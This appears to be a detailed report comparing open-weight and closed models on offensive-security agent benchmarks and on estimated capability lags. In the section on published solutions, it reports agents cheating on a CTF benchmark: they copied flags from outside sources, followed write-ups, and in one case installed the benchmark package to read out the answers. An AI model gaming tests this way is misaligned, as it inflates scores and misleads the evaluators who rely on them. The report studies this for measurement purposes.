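With the same scaffold, Cyber-Zero training raised the number of tasks that Qwen3-32B solved across the three collections from 71 to 108 of 323. CTF-Dojo training raised it to 103 with about a twentieth as many trajectories, so real environments seem to have produced more useful examples. On average, both trained models outperformed DeepSeek-V3, which had helped generate their training data, mainly because of their results on NYU CTF Bench. On Cybench, the hardest collection, DeepSeek-V3 solved 11 tasks and each trained model solved seven.

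Training on software issues did not transfer to security tasks. In EnIGMA+, SWE-agent-LM-32B, the *SWE-smith* model that had improved so much on SWE-bench Verified, solved 12.7% of the 323 security tasks, compared with 23.2% for the Qwen2.5-Coder model it was trained from. The 7-billion-parameter version solved none and often failed to follow the instructions, which Zhuo and colleagues attribute to overfitting on software engineering. Cyber-Zero training reversed the loss, raising the 32B model's score to 26.3%. A model's coding score can therefore be a poor predictor of its security score, at least when its training was narrow.

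Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved 68.1% of InterCode-CTF tasks in the EnIGMA+ scaffold and 58% in the scaffold that Wei and colleagues used. The EnIGMA+ run covered 91 tasks with a limit of 40 turns, while the other covered 36 tasks with a limit of 20, so the ten-point gap is at best a rough indication of the scaffold's effect.

Faults in the environment can also look like failures of the model. When Zhuo and colleagues varied details such as port numbers and file locations between attempts, Qwen3-Coder solved 211 of the CTF-Dojo challenges within four attempts, compared with 169 when the set-up stayed the same. This was partly because a new set-up sometimes worked where the old one had been faulty.

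### Published solutions

The write-ups that made this training possible also make old challenges less reliable tests, because a model may have memorised a solution or looked it up.

Results on NYU CTF Bench gave an early sign of memorisation. Claude 3 scored 1,500 points on challenges from the 2022 CSAW final, above the human median of 1,321, but zero on those from 2023. Zhang and colleagues point out that the 2023 contest took place after the model's training data ended. However, as few as three challenges can be worth 1,500 points, so the difference could also be due to chance.

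In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) tested for memorisation more directly, using three closed models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash). They entered agents in five live contests, before any solutions were public, as a single team but tracked each agent's progress separately. The agents solved 6.3% of the live challenges and 14.4% of those in NYU CTF Bench. The live contests may have been harder, so memorisation may not explain the whole gap.

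Lee and colleagues also told two of the models to rely on reasoning rather than anything they remembered about the challenge, and the number of NYU tasks solved fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. Some of the lost successes probably came from memory, but the instruction may also have discouraged the models from using legitimate knowledge. Models also can't reliably ignore what they have learned.

Looking up solutions had a clearer effect. An agent called D-CIPHER solved 12.59% of 180 NYU tasks without web search and 24.07% with it. Across three models, the total rose from 68 solved tasks to 130, a gain of 62. The logs contained 71 attempts to cheat. In 63, the agent copied a flag from an outside source, and in the other eight it followed a write-up. One agent installed the benchmark's software package, which contains all the flags, and read out the answer. Cheating could account for most or all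 of the gain, although contestants also use web search legitimately to read about techniques.

Write-ups help models solve more challenges even when the flags are removed from them. Zhuo and colleagues tested models on the CTF-Dojo challenges with and without these write-ups. With them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's solve rate rose from 36.2% to 46.4%, DeepSeek-V3's from 30.4% to 33.9% and Qwen3-14B's from 12.9% to 21.1%. Only 150 of the 658 challenges had a matching write-up. If the whole difference came from those, write-ups added about 54 solved challenges for Qwen3-14B, more than a third of the 150.

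The results from *CTFusion* don't show how much memorisation inflates the scores of open-weight models. Most of the open-weight models in the EnIGMA+ table solved only about 5% of the tasks in NYU CTF Bench, so memorisation can't have added more than about 5 percentage points to their scores there. It could even have widened the gap between open and closed models on that benchmark, if the closed models had memorised more. That might help explain why DeepSeek-V3 was one task behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the newer Cybench challenges but 23 behind on the older NYU ones. Nobody has tested this explanation, however, and the two benchmarks also emphasise different skills.

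### Which collections still separate models

InterCode-CTF no longer separates strong models. Turtayev and colleagues declared it saturated in December 2024, and by August 2025 the two trained Qwen models scored within four tasks of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It still separates small models, since Qwen3-8B solved 41.8% of the tasks and Qwen3-14B solved 60.4%.

The best scores in EnIGMA+ in mid-2025 were 18.2% on NYU CTF Bench and 30.0% on Cybench, and both benchmarks distinguished between the models of that time. Those results are poor evidence of how much room the benchmarks leave for newer models, including the successors of Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, to improve. AISI's 2026 tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro used its own narrow cyber tasks instead of these benchmarks.

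Each collection also has a weakness that newer models make worse. Cybench has only 40 tasks, so a score of 30% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and the benchmark can detect only large differences. Its challenges all date from 2024 or earlier, and its developers published a working solution with each one. NYU CTF Bench has more tasks, but anyone can download its flags. Researchers now have to check the logs behind high scores on either benchmark, though this can't rule out memorised solutions.

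Live contests avoid both problems, but their difficulty varies from one event to the next, so a fair comparison requires all the models to enter the same contest. Open weights make this easier because an evaluator can keep an old model and run it again beside a new one. Lee and colleagues had to leave Claude 3.5 Sonnet out of one experiment because Anthropic had withdrawn the version they were using.

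## How do open-weight models perform in penetration testing and on real vulnerabilities?

Flaws in ordinary software are accidental, unlike capture-the-flag challenges, which contest organisers design to be solved. Researchers test agents on these accidental flaws in two main ways. In penetration testing, an agent attacks a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. In vulnerability reproduction, an agent gets a description of a known flaw and must produce an input that triggers it. In an early test in 2024, open-weight models could not exploit any of the known flaws. By 2026, models small enough to run on one graphics card could reproduce many known flaws, and the scores of larger models depended heavily on the scaffold.

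### Eight models without a success

Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, collected 15 flaws in websites, container software and Python packages. A one-day vulnerability is a publicly known flaw that some users have not yet patched. They gave an agent a web browser, web search, a terminal, a file editor and a code interpreter. Its scaffold was 91 lines of code and followed ReAct, a simple pattern in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. The agent could also read each flaw's entry in a public database, which describes the flaw but often not how to exploit it.

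GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws within five attempts, and 40% of its individual attempts succeeded. The closed GPT-3.5 and eight open-weight models, including Llama 2 and Mixtral, exploited none. The open-weight models failed in all 600 of their attempts, five per model on each flaw.

GPT-4 relied heavily on the database entry. Without it, the model identified the right flaw in five cases but exploited only one. The 13 successes therefore show that GPT-4 could turn a published description into a working attack, but they don't show that it could find flaws by itself.

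The scaffold may have contributed to the open-weight models' zero scores. Fang and colleagues observed that these models seemed much worse at using tools, but gave no breakdown of the failures. GPT-4's average run took in 347,000 tokens over about 24 actions, or roughly 14,000 per action, because the tools often returned whole web pages. Llama 2's context window held only about 4,000 tokens. The OpenAI models also ran through OpenAI's own agent service, while the others used an open-source library. None of the open-weight models succeeded in this set-up, but the results don't show how close any of them came.

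### Dividing the work

*AutoPenBench* (Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues, 2024) is a larger test with 33 vulnerable systems. Twenty-two resemble exercises from a security course, and 11 contain real flaws disclosed between 2014 and 2024. Each system contains a hidden flag, and the benchmark also tracks intermediate milestones, so a failed run still shows how far the agent got.

An agent based on GPT-4o solved seven of 33 tasks (21%) on its own. When a person split each task into subtasks and assigned them one at a time, it solved 21 (64%). On the 11 real vulnerabilities, it went from one success to eight. The person could also point out mistakes, so part of the gain came from human expertise. But the agent also started each subtask with an empty memory and a short report on its progress, and software can clear the memory and supply the report too.

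Penetration-testing frameworks try to automate this division of labour. A planner keeps a list of tasks and decides what to do next. An executor turns the next task into a command, runs it and returns the output. A memory stores a summary of the findings so the planner doesn't have to reread the whole record. One model can fill all these roles, with a different prompt for each.

*VulnBot* (Kong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) first examined why open-weight models failed without such a framework, by running Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B five times on each of AutoPenBench's 22 basic tasks. Loss of context, such as machines or facts the models had already found, caused 42% of the failures. Tool failures caused another 20%, and wrong command parameters 19%.

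VulnBot splits a test into three phases: gathering information about the target, looking for weaknesses and exploiting them. In each phase, the planner arranges tasks in a graph that records their dependencies. The framework checks the result after every task, keeps the completed tasks and revises the plan for the failed ones. If a command returns more than 8,000 characters, the model extracts the important parts. A summariser passes the findings from each phase to the next.

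### The same Llama weights in VulnBot

The table shows how many AutoPenBench tasks each setup solved. PentestGPT is an earlier framework designed for a human operator, which Kong and colleagues modified to run automatically.

| Model | Set-up | All tasks (33) | Real flaws (11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Unaided | 3 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | PentestGPT | 3 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | VulnBot | 10 | 3 |
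| Llama 3.3 70B | Unaided | 2 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | PentestGPT | 2 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | VulnBot | 6 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | AutoPenBench's agent | 7 | 1 |

VulnBot roughly tripled the number of tasks each model solved, while PentestGPT made no difference, so dividing the work isn't enough by itself to make a framework helpful.

Llama 3.1 405B in VulnBot also appears to beat GPT-4o, but this comparison is misleading. Kong and colleagues ran every task five times, for a total of 165 runs, and VulnBot completed 19 of them. The ten tasks in the table must therefore be those it solved at least once. Its success rate per run was:

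19 / 165 ≈ 11.5%

The unaided model completed seven runs, or 4.2%. Gioacchini and colleagues, who reported GPT-4o's 21%, appear to have counted one run per task, so GPT-4o was probably still well ahead on a single attempt. But GPT-4o was allowed more steps, with up to 30 on basic tasks and 60 on real vulnerabilities, compared with 15 for VulnBot. One VulnBot step can, however, involve several calls to the model.

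Kong and colleagues then removed parts of VulnBot and reran Llama 3.1 405B on the 11 real flaws. The full system completed 55 subtasks. It completed 37 without the task graph, 32 without separate roles and 27 without the summariser, and it did not finish a whole task in any of these three cases. The unaided model had completed 29 subtasks, slightly more than VulnBot did without its summariser. Removing the summariser hurt performance most, which fits the earlier finding that lost context was the main cause of failure.

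The AutoPenBench comparison did not include DeepSeek-V3. Kong and colleagues tested it in VulnBot on six practice machines from another benchmark and reported the best of five runs for each machine. It completed 83% of the subtasks on one machine and 71% on another, while Llama 3.1 405B completed 33% and 57% in the same framework. These results suggest that DeepSeek-V3 worked well in VulnBot, but they don't measure how much VulnBot improved its performance.

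Retrieval also helped on some of these machines. When VulnBot could search a collection of security reference texts, Llama 3.1 405B completed one machine from start to finish, which it had not done without the texts. But the machines are public, and the texts may have included their solutions. Kong and colleagues do not report checking for this.

### Choosing tasks instead of writing commands

VulnBot still requires the model to write every command correctly. Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) removed this requirement in *Incalmo* after finding that models working through a shell carried out only 1% to 30% of the tasks needed to attack a network of several computers. The models also worked on irrelevant tasks and filled their context with output.

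In Incalmo, the model chooses high-level tasks, such as exploring part of a network, and specialised programs carry them out with methods that security experts would use. Separate services record what the agent knows about the network and which computers it controls, so the model can query them instead of keeping everything in its context.

The test used 40 emulated networks of 22 to 50 computers each, so it resembles AISI's cyber ranges more than AutoPenBench. An attack succeeded if the agent reached at least one critical computer or set of data. With Claude Sonnet 4, Incalmo succeeded on 37 networks and the best shell-based set-up on three. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15. The smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 also succeeded on most networks, and Singer and colleagues conclude that the high-level tasks mattered more than model size.

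The specialised programs explain some of this success. But Caldera, an existing tool with more than 1,000 prepared actions and no language model, also did badly on a sample of ten networks, so prepared actions alone were not enough.

Both Claude models are closed, so these results show the effect of the design but not what it does for open-weight models. Singer and colleagues also tried DeepSeek and Llama 3 models in the shell-based set-ups, but left out the scores because the models did not follow instructions and could not run shell commands correctly. Incalmo handles the shell commands, so such models might gain even more from it than Claude did. A direct test would run them with and without Incalmo.

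### Reproducing known crashes

Writing a correct command is only part of the problem when the target is a flaw deep in a large program. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from 1,507 such flaws in 188 open-source projects. The flaws come from Google's fuzzing service, which feeds programs huge numbers of random inputs and records the crashes.

In the main version of the task, an agent gets the unpatched code and a description of the flaw, and has to produce an input that triggers it. The evaluator runs this input on the program before and after the fix, and the agent succeeds if only the old version crashes. Both versions include checks that crash the program when it misuses memory, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. But a crash is not a usable attack, and an agent that triggers a different genuine flaw gets no credit.

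Wang and colleagues report that GPT-5 scored 22.0% with extended reasoning and 7.7% without it. Open-weight models fine-tuned to fix software issues, including those from SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym, scored at most 2.0%. SWE-agent-LM had done similarly badly on capture-the-flag tasks.

Developers now often report CyberGym scores for new models, but the set-ups can differ. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a report on training security models, compares developer-reported scores for closed models with scores for open-weight models run in Claude Code, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

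### Twelve configurations on one graphics card

In *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, García-Carrasco and colleagues used one scaffold, Pi, and varied the model. They ran 12 configurations of Qwen models on a single graphics card with 96 GB of memory. Each configuration attempted ten CyberGym tasks three times, with up to two hours per run. The agent had no internet access or compiler.

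Each configuration succeeded in 12 to 21 of its 30 runs, and together they succeeded in 211 of 360. The table shows the seven uncompressed models and a compressed version of the newest one. The last column covers the four hardest tasks.

| Model | All runs (30) | Hard tasks (12) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 14 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 12 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 14 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 18 | 1 |
| Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | 21 | 4 |
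| Qwen3.6 27B | 21 | 4 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 21 | 4 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, 8-bit | 21 | 8 |

The totals overstate the models' ability and understate the differences between them, because on two of the ten tasks even an empty file triggers the flaw, and 68 of 72 runs succeeded. Without those two tasks, the success rate falls from 59% to 50%. On the hard tasks, newer models did clearly better than older ones of the same size, but 12 runs are too few to rank configurations that differ by one or two successes.

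Compression, which stores each weight with fewer bits, did little harm here. Qwen3.5 27B shrank from 54 GB to 14 GB at 4 bits and succeeded in 19 runs, compared with 18 for the uncompressed version. The 8-bit version of Qwen3.8 27B did better on the hard tasks than the uncompressed version, partly because it generated text almost twice as fast. The uncompressed version ran out of time in seven of its 12 runs on those tasks, so its score reflects the time limit as much as the model's ability.

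García-Carrasco and colleagues also read individual trajectories, mainly from 36 runs on GraphicsMagick, an image-processing program. In almost every run, including those that failed, the agent named the faulty function and the missing check within its first few messages, but it had difficulty building a file that would trigger the flaw. In 13 runs, it never wrote the file's opening signature correctly, so GraphicsMagick rejected every file before reaching the flaw, and all 13 runs failed. Of the 16 runs with a correct signature from the start, 12 succeeded.

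Agents dealt with this mistake differently. One submitted 243 different files, all with the same wrong first byte, while repeating the same reasoning almost word for word. Another inspected its own file after 27 failures, noticed the error and succeeded on the next attempt. The evaluator's response was little help because it looked the same to the agent whether a file was rejected or harmless.

This makes retrying within a run less useful. Across all ten tasks, 48.5% of the runs that submitted anything succeeded with their first file. After a first failure, the second file succeeded 14.8% of the time, and each later one only about 3% of the time. Starting a new run may work better, since it does not carry over the old mistake. The configuration that submitted 243 failed files on GraphicsMagick in one run solved the same task in another run with its eighth file.

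### Larger models with better feedback

If agents fail because they can't tell what is wrong with an input, better feedback should help. *SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 60 tasks from 16 real C and C++ programs. Each task specifies a branch, a point where the program chooses between two paths, and the agent has to write an input that makes the program take a particular path. A fuzzer had already found such an input for each task, so every task is possible, but those inputs are not public.

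The agent gets no feedback in one version of the test and can check how close its input came in the other. The table shows the success rates of five open-weight models in two scaffolds, with no-feedback rates in brackets. It omits two Qwen Max models because several models in that line are closed.

| Model | Claude Code | Terminus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 41.7% (26.7%) | 10.0% (6.9%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 35.0% (8.3%) | 20.7% (2.0%) |
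| Kimi K2.6 | 35.0% (8.3%) | 3.7% (3.6%) |
| Kimi K3 | 35.0% (25.0%) | Not tested |
| GLM-5.1 | 23.3% (1.7%) | 1.7% (1.7%) |

In Claude Code, feedback raised the five models' average from 14% to 34%. It helped them both reach the right function and satisfy the condition there. With feedback, they reached the function in 219 of 300 runs and took the required path in 102. So the larger models, like the small Qwen models, had trouble producing the right input even after reaching the right function.

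The choice of scaffold mattered even more for some models. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6 each scored more than 31 points higher in Claude Code than in Terminus 2, a wider gap than any in *Claw-SWE-Bench*. Kimi K2.6 scored 16.7% in Kimi Code, its developer's own scaffold, which was lower than its score in Claude Code.

Kimi K2.6 typically made 242 tool calls per run in Terminus 2, compared with 68 in Kimi Code, and checked its inputs about six times as often, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the low scores in Terminus 2. One possible cause is that the model loses its earlier reasoning. DeepSeek had warned that Terminus's message format does this to an older model, but Shi and colleagues did not test this explanation.

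Reasoning effort also affected the scores. In Claude Code, GLM-5.1 scored 23.3% at its default setting and 38.3% at high effort, almost matching GLM-5.2's default score. Rankings at default settings may therefore partly reflect each developer's choice of default effort.

Reaching a branch is only an indirect measure of finding a flaw. In a separate test, Shi and colleagues gave agents 12 hours per program to explore 11 programs that a fuzzer had already tested for 72 hours. GLM-5.2 found five confirmed bugs, Kimi K2.6 four and DeepSeek-V4-Pro two, with some overlap between models. The bugs included ordinary malfunctions as well as crashes, so the counts don't measure how many an attacker could exploit.

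### Small samples and missing defenders

These studies use so few tasks that only the larger differences in their results are reliable. A success rate of 35% on SWE-Test's 60 tasks has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, and each model attempted each task only once. GLM-5.2's lead of 6.7 points over DeepSeek-V4-Pro could easily be due to chance, but the 31.7-point gap between its own results with different scaffolds is too large for that. On AutoPenBench, a model that solves 10 of 33 tasks has a standard error of 8 points, which doesn't account for how many attempts it had.

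None of the scores reflects whether a defender would have noticed the agent. This matters little for vulnerability reproduction, which an attacker can do on a private copy, but much more for penetration testing. On AutoPenBench, the GPT-4o agent often got into machines through automated password guessing, which a monitored system could detect. VulnBot's ten solved tasks also depended on five attempts at each, and a defender who noticed a failed attempt might fix the weakness before the next one.

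The tests also stopped VulnBot after 15 steps and limited the Qwen models to two hours per run. An attacker with the same weights could allow more steps and more time, so the scores may understate what these agents could do with a private copy of the software. The scores may still overstate what the agents could do against a guarded network.

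## How many months do open-weight models trail closed ones on agentic tasks?

The leading open-weight models of spring 2026 trail closed models by about 2 to 8 months, depending on the estimate. Evaluators use benchmark scores to estimate this lag, which is the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards.

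### From scores to months

The developer yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gives a simple rule:

lag = D − T

Here D is the release date of the open-weight model, and T is the earliest release date of any closed model that scored at least as high.

In AISI's July 2026 data, GLM-5.2 did about as well on short cyber tasks as the closed models Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-5.3-Codex came out on February 5, 2026 and GLM-5.2 on June 16, so the lag is 131 days, or 4.3 months.

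Lags change in jumps because closed developers release models months apart. An open-weight model might score slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025, but lower than Opus 4.6. The rule would date its lag from Opus 4.6, while an evaluator looking for the closest score would date it from Opus 4.5. If the model came out on the same day as GLM-5.2, its lag would be about 4 months under the rule and almost 7 using the closest score. AISI looks for closed models with comparable performance, which leaves some room for judgement.

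A lag also can't be measured until an open-weight model catches up. In April 2026, the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen, and the open-weight GLM-5.2 did not match them in June. If an open-weight model first matches them in January 2027, the lag will be about nine months. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

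### Short tasks and a long attack

AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because each may have been the most cyber-capable open-weight model when it came out. The short tasks cover skills such as finding vulnerabilities, reverse engineering and cryptography. AISI used 70 of its 96 tasks to allow comparison with older models' results. Eighteen of these suit a technical person with little security experience, 25 suit an apprentice, 19 suit a practitioner with at least three years' experience, and eight suit an expert with at least ten. Each model attempted every task five times, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and AISI averaged the success rates.

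GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier at all four levels of difficulty, although the expert level has only eight tasks, too few for a reliable comparison. DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. When AISI ran all 96 tasks with 50 million tokens each, the closest matches were the same closed models, so the low token limit doesn't explain these lags.

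The longer test was a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network with about 20 machines. An attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI gave each model ten runs of up to 100 million tokens and recorded the average number of steps completed.

GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which puts its lag at just under 7 months. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had come out 7 months earlier and was not among the best cyber models even then. V4-Pro therefore lagged by at least 7 months, and by more if an older closed model would have matched it.

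AISI's headline figure of 4 to 7 months covers GLM-5.2's results on both the short tasks and the cyber range, but DeepSeek V4-Pro's result only on the short tasks. AISI also reports that the gap has narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured internally for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The short-task results support this for both models, but DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag on the cyber range could still fall within the older interval.

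AISI considers the range results weaker evidence than those from the short tasks because it has fewer ranges, though its other ranges gave broadly consistent results. The simulated networks also have no active defenders, and agents face no penalty for setting off alerts.

### The test of Kimi K3

As promised, AISI tested Kimi K3 next, working with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23, a few days before Moonshot AI planned to release the weights.

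On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. According to the trade publication TechInformed, later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. The difference between 17 and 28.5 may therefore understate how far Kimi K3 was behind.

Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten runs, so its other nine runs must have averaged about 15 steps. The two most reliable closed models had finished it in six and seven of ten runs. One success in ten shows that Kimi K3 could complete the attack, but its true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

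The evaluators also used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop working exploits for 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. A model earns credit for each milestone on the way to running code of its own choosing. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the final milestone, while the strongest models reached it for 20 of the 41 on average.

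UK AISI and CAISI do not convert these results into months, but other CAISI data give a minimum. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the closed model GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% on ExploitBench, higher than Kimi K3. GPT-5.5 came out in April, about three months before Kimi K3, so Kimi K3's lag on this benchmark was at least that long. The two assessments list slightly different scores for GLM-5.2 (21.4% and 24%), but the difference is much smaller than GPT-5.5's lead over Kimi K3. The Decoder considers the Kimi K3 results consistent with a gap of 4 to 7 months, but they are also consistent with a longer one.

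Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that its developer, Moonshot AI, chose to publish, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). On ExploitBench, however, CAISI had measured Opus 4.8 at 38.1%, six points above Kimi K3.

### METR's time horizons

METR measures how long a task an agent can complete, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. It has skilled people attempt its tasks, which mainly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records their times. It runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

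The table shows METR's results for four open-weight models. The lags come from the release dates of the closed models with similar results.

| Open-weight model | Released | 50% time horizon | Closed model for comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | About 30 minutes | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 6 months |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | About 35 minutes | o1-preview (September 2024) | 4 months |
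| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 45 minutes | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | At least 5 months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 58 minutes | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | About 8 months |

METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) places DeepSeek-V3 level with the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet and below the updated version of October 2024. METR also found V3's performance very sensitive to the scaffold. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) describes R1 as only marginally better than V3 and slightly better than o1-preview. The lag for gpt-oss-120b is a minimum because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a longer time horizon, and an older closed model might already have reached 45 minutes.

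METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added no open-weight model between Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and its May 2026 update, so it includes no time horizon for DeepSeek V4-Pro, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. METR says it has limited capacity and doesn't try to cover every model. Open-weight models also need extra preparation, because METR must find a hosting company that runs the model correctly and doesn't keep the private tasks.

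The four open-weight results in the table can't be compared directly with those of new closed models, because they predate changes that METR (2026) made to its set of tasks and the software that runs them. METR then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models, and GPT-5's rose from 2 hours and 17 minutes to 3 hours and 34 minutes, although the model itself hadn't changed.

In a forum post based on METR's older data, louismegatron argues that Chinese open-weight models could come close to leading US models by simply running twice. If an open-weight model succeeds on a task with probability p and a closed model with probability q, the number of attempts needed to match the closed model is:

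n = ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − p)

With p = 40% and q = 64%, two attempts are enough. But as with pass@k, the formula doesn't work on a success rate averaged over many tasks. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If its success rate on the mixed tasks is 50%, a second attempt raises its overall rate from 50% to about 58%. Applying the formula to the average would wrongly predict 75%. The argument also assumes that someone can recognise the successful attempt.

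### The US government's evaluations

CAISI runs models on a fixed set of benchmarks and combines the results into a single scale. CAISI (2026) explains the method in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4-Pro. It borrows from psychometrics, which uses exam results to estimate both the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions. The chance that model i succeeds on task j is:

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

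Here θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the difference into a probability. CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results and rescales the abilities so that 400 points correspond to ten times the odds of success. DeepSeek V4-Pro received 800 points and Opus 4.6 received 999, which gives Opus 4.6 about 3.1 times the odds:

10^(199/400) ≈ 3.1

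On a task that Opus 4.6 solves half the time, DeepSeek V4-Pro would therefore be expected to succeed about 24% of the time.

CAISI puts DeepSeek V4-Pro about 8 months behind closed models, roughly level with GPT-5. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked similar to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which would put it about two months behind. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it couldn't have picked them to make the model look weak.

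CAISI found that GLM-5.2 performed similarly to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, overall and to Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks. That puts it about 6 months behind overall and about 4 months behind in cyber. The cyber result agrees with AISI's results on short tasks, although CAISI instead used its own implementation of ExploitBench and a set of capture-the-flag challenges.

The two models' overall lags are not strictly comparable. CAISI's comparison for DeepSeek V4-Pro included abstract reasoning, one of the model's weakest areas, but the assessment of GLM-5.2 did not. Both overall figures also give mathematics and science as much weight as cybersecurity and software engineering, so they measure more than agentic work.

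CAISI's results for the agentic benchmarks show where the open-weight models were furthest behind.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4-Pro | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (public) | 74% | 75% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (private) | 44% | 42% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (public) | 32%, estimated from a subset | 39% | 46% | 71% |

In PortBench, an agent rewrites a command-line tool in another programming language, and CAISI checks the result with hidden tests. The two open-weight models were within 5 points of Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified but 16 to 18 points behind it on PortBench.

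The measured lag depends on which closed models evaluators include. In an earlier CAISI evaluation, published in December 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking scored below both closed models in the comparison, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, on two cyber benchmarks and SWE-bench Verified. Opus 4 came out in May 2025, five and a half months before Kimi K2 Thinking, so the lag on all three benchmarks was at least that long.

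In the same results, however, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss solved 49.5% of the Cybench tasks, more than Opus 4 (46.9%). Only GPT-5 did better, with 73.5%, and OpenAI released it in the same week as gpt-oss. Compared with only those two closed models, gpt-oss had practically no lag. But CAISI's table doesn't include other closed models from that spring, such as OpenAI's o3, which may have reached 49.5% earlier.

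### General indices

Indices that combine many benchmarks tend to give shorter lags. Epoch AI estimated an average lag of 3 months on its Capabilities Index, using models released up to October 2025. It put the corresponding score gap at about 7 points, similar to the gap between o3 and GPT-5. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to the same month, gives a range of 4 to 8 months based on data from outside AISI.

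yaroslavvb applied the rule D − T to an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, using scores from June 2026. GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind, matching the closed GPT-5.4, and DeepSeek V4-Pro was 2.2 months behind, matching Claude Sonnet 4.6. The same snapshot gave GLM-5.2 a score of 51, compared with 60 for Claude Fable 5, the best closed model at the time. A lag of 3.4 months therefore didn't mean that GLM-5.2 was close to the best closed model available.

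Estimates of DeepSeek-V3's lag vary widely with the measure used. Epoch AI's scores put it 3.5 months behind OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, while METR's comparison with the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives 6 months. On the Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb found a lag of 9.8 months, the longest in that dataset. Part of the difference arises because the index uses tests that are hard for current models. yaroslavvb warns that older models score so low on these tests that their ranking is unreliable.

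### Why estimates for the same model differ

The table collects the lags for the two models with the most estimates. The last row for DeepSeek V4-Pro is a minimum.

| Measure | Evaluator | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks chosen by the developer | Compared by CAISI | Not estimated | About 2 months |
| Artificial Analysis index | yaroslavvb | 3.4 months | 2.2 months |
| Short cyber tasks | AISI | 4 months | 5 months |
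| Cyber benchmarks | CAISI | 4 months | Not estimated |
| All CAISI benchmarks | CAISI | 6 months | 8 months |
| Long cyber range | AISI | Just under 7 months | At least 7 months |

**Task length.** Both models were further behind on AISI's range than on its short tasks. The comparison is useful because the same organisation ran both tests and they cover the same field. A long attack requires an agent to keep track of what it has learned and recover from mistakes over many steps, which short tasks hardly measure. But a single hard step could also have held back every run, in which case the results would be weak evidence of a model's ability to do long tasks.

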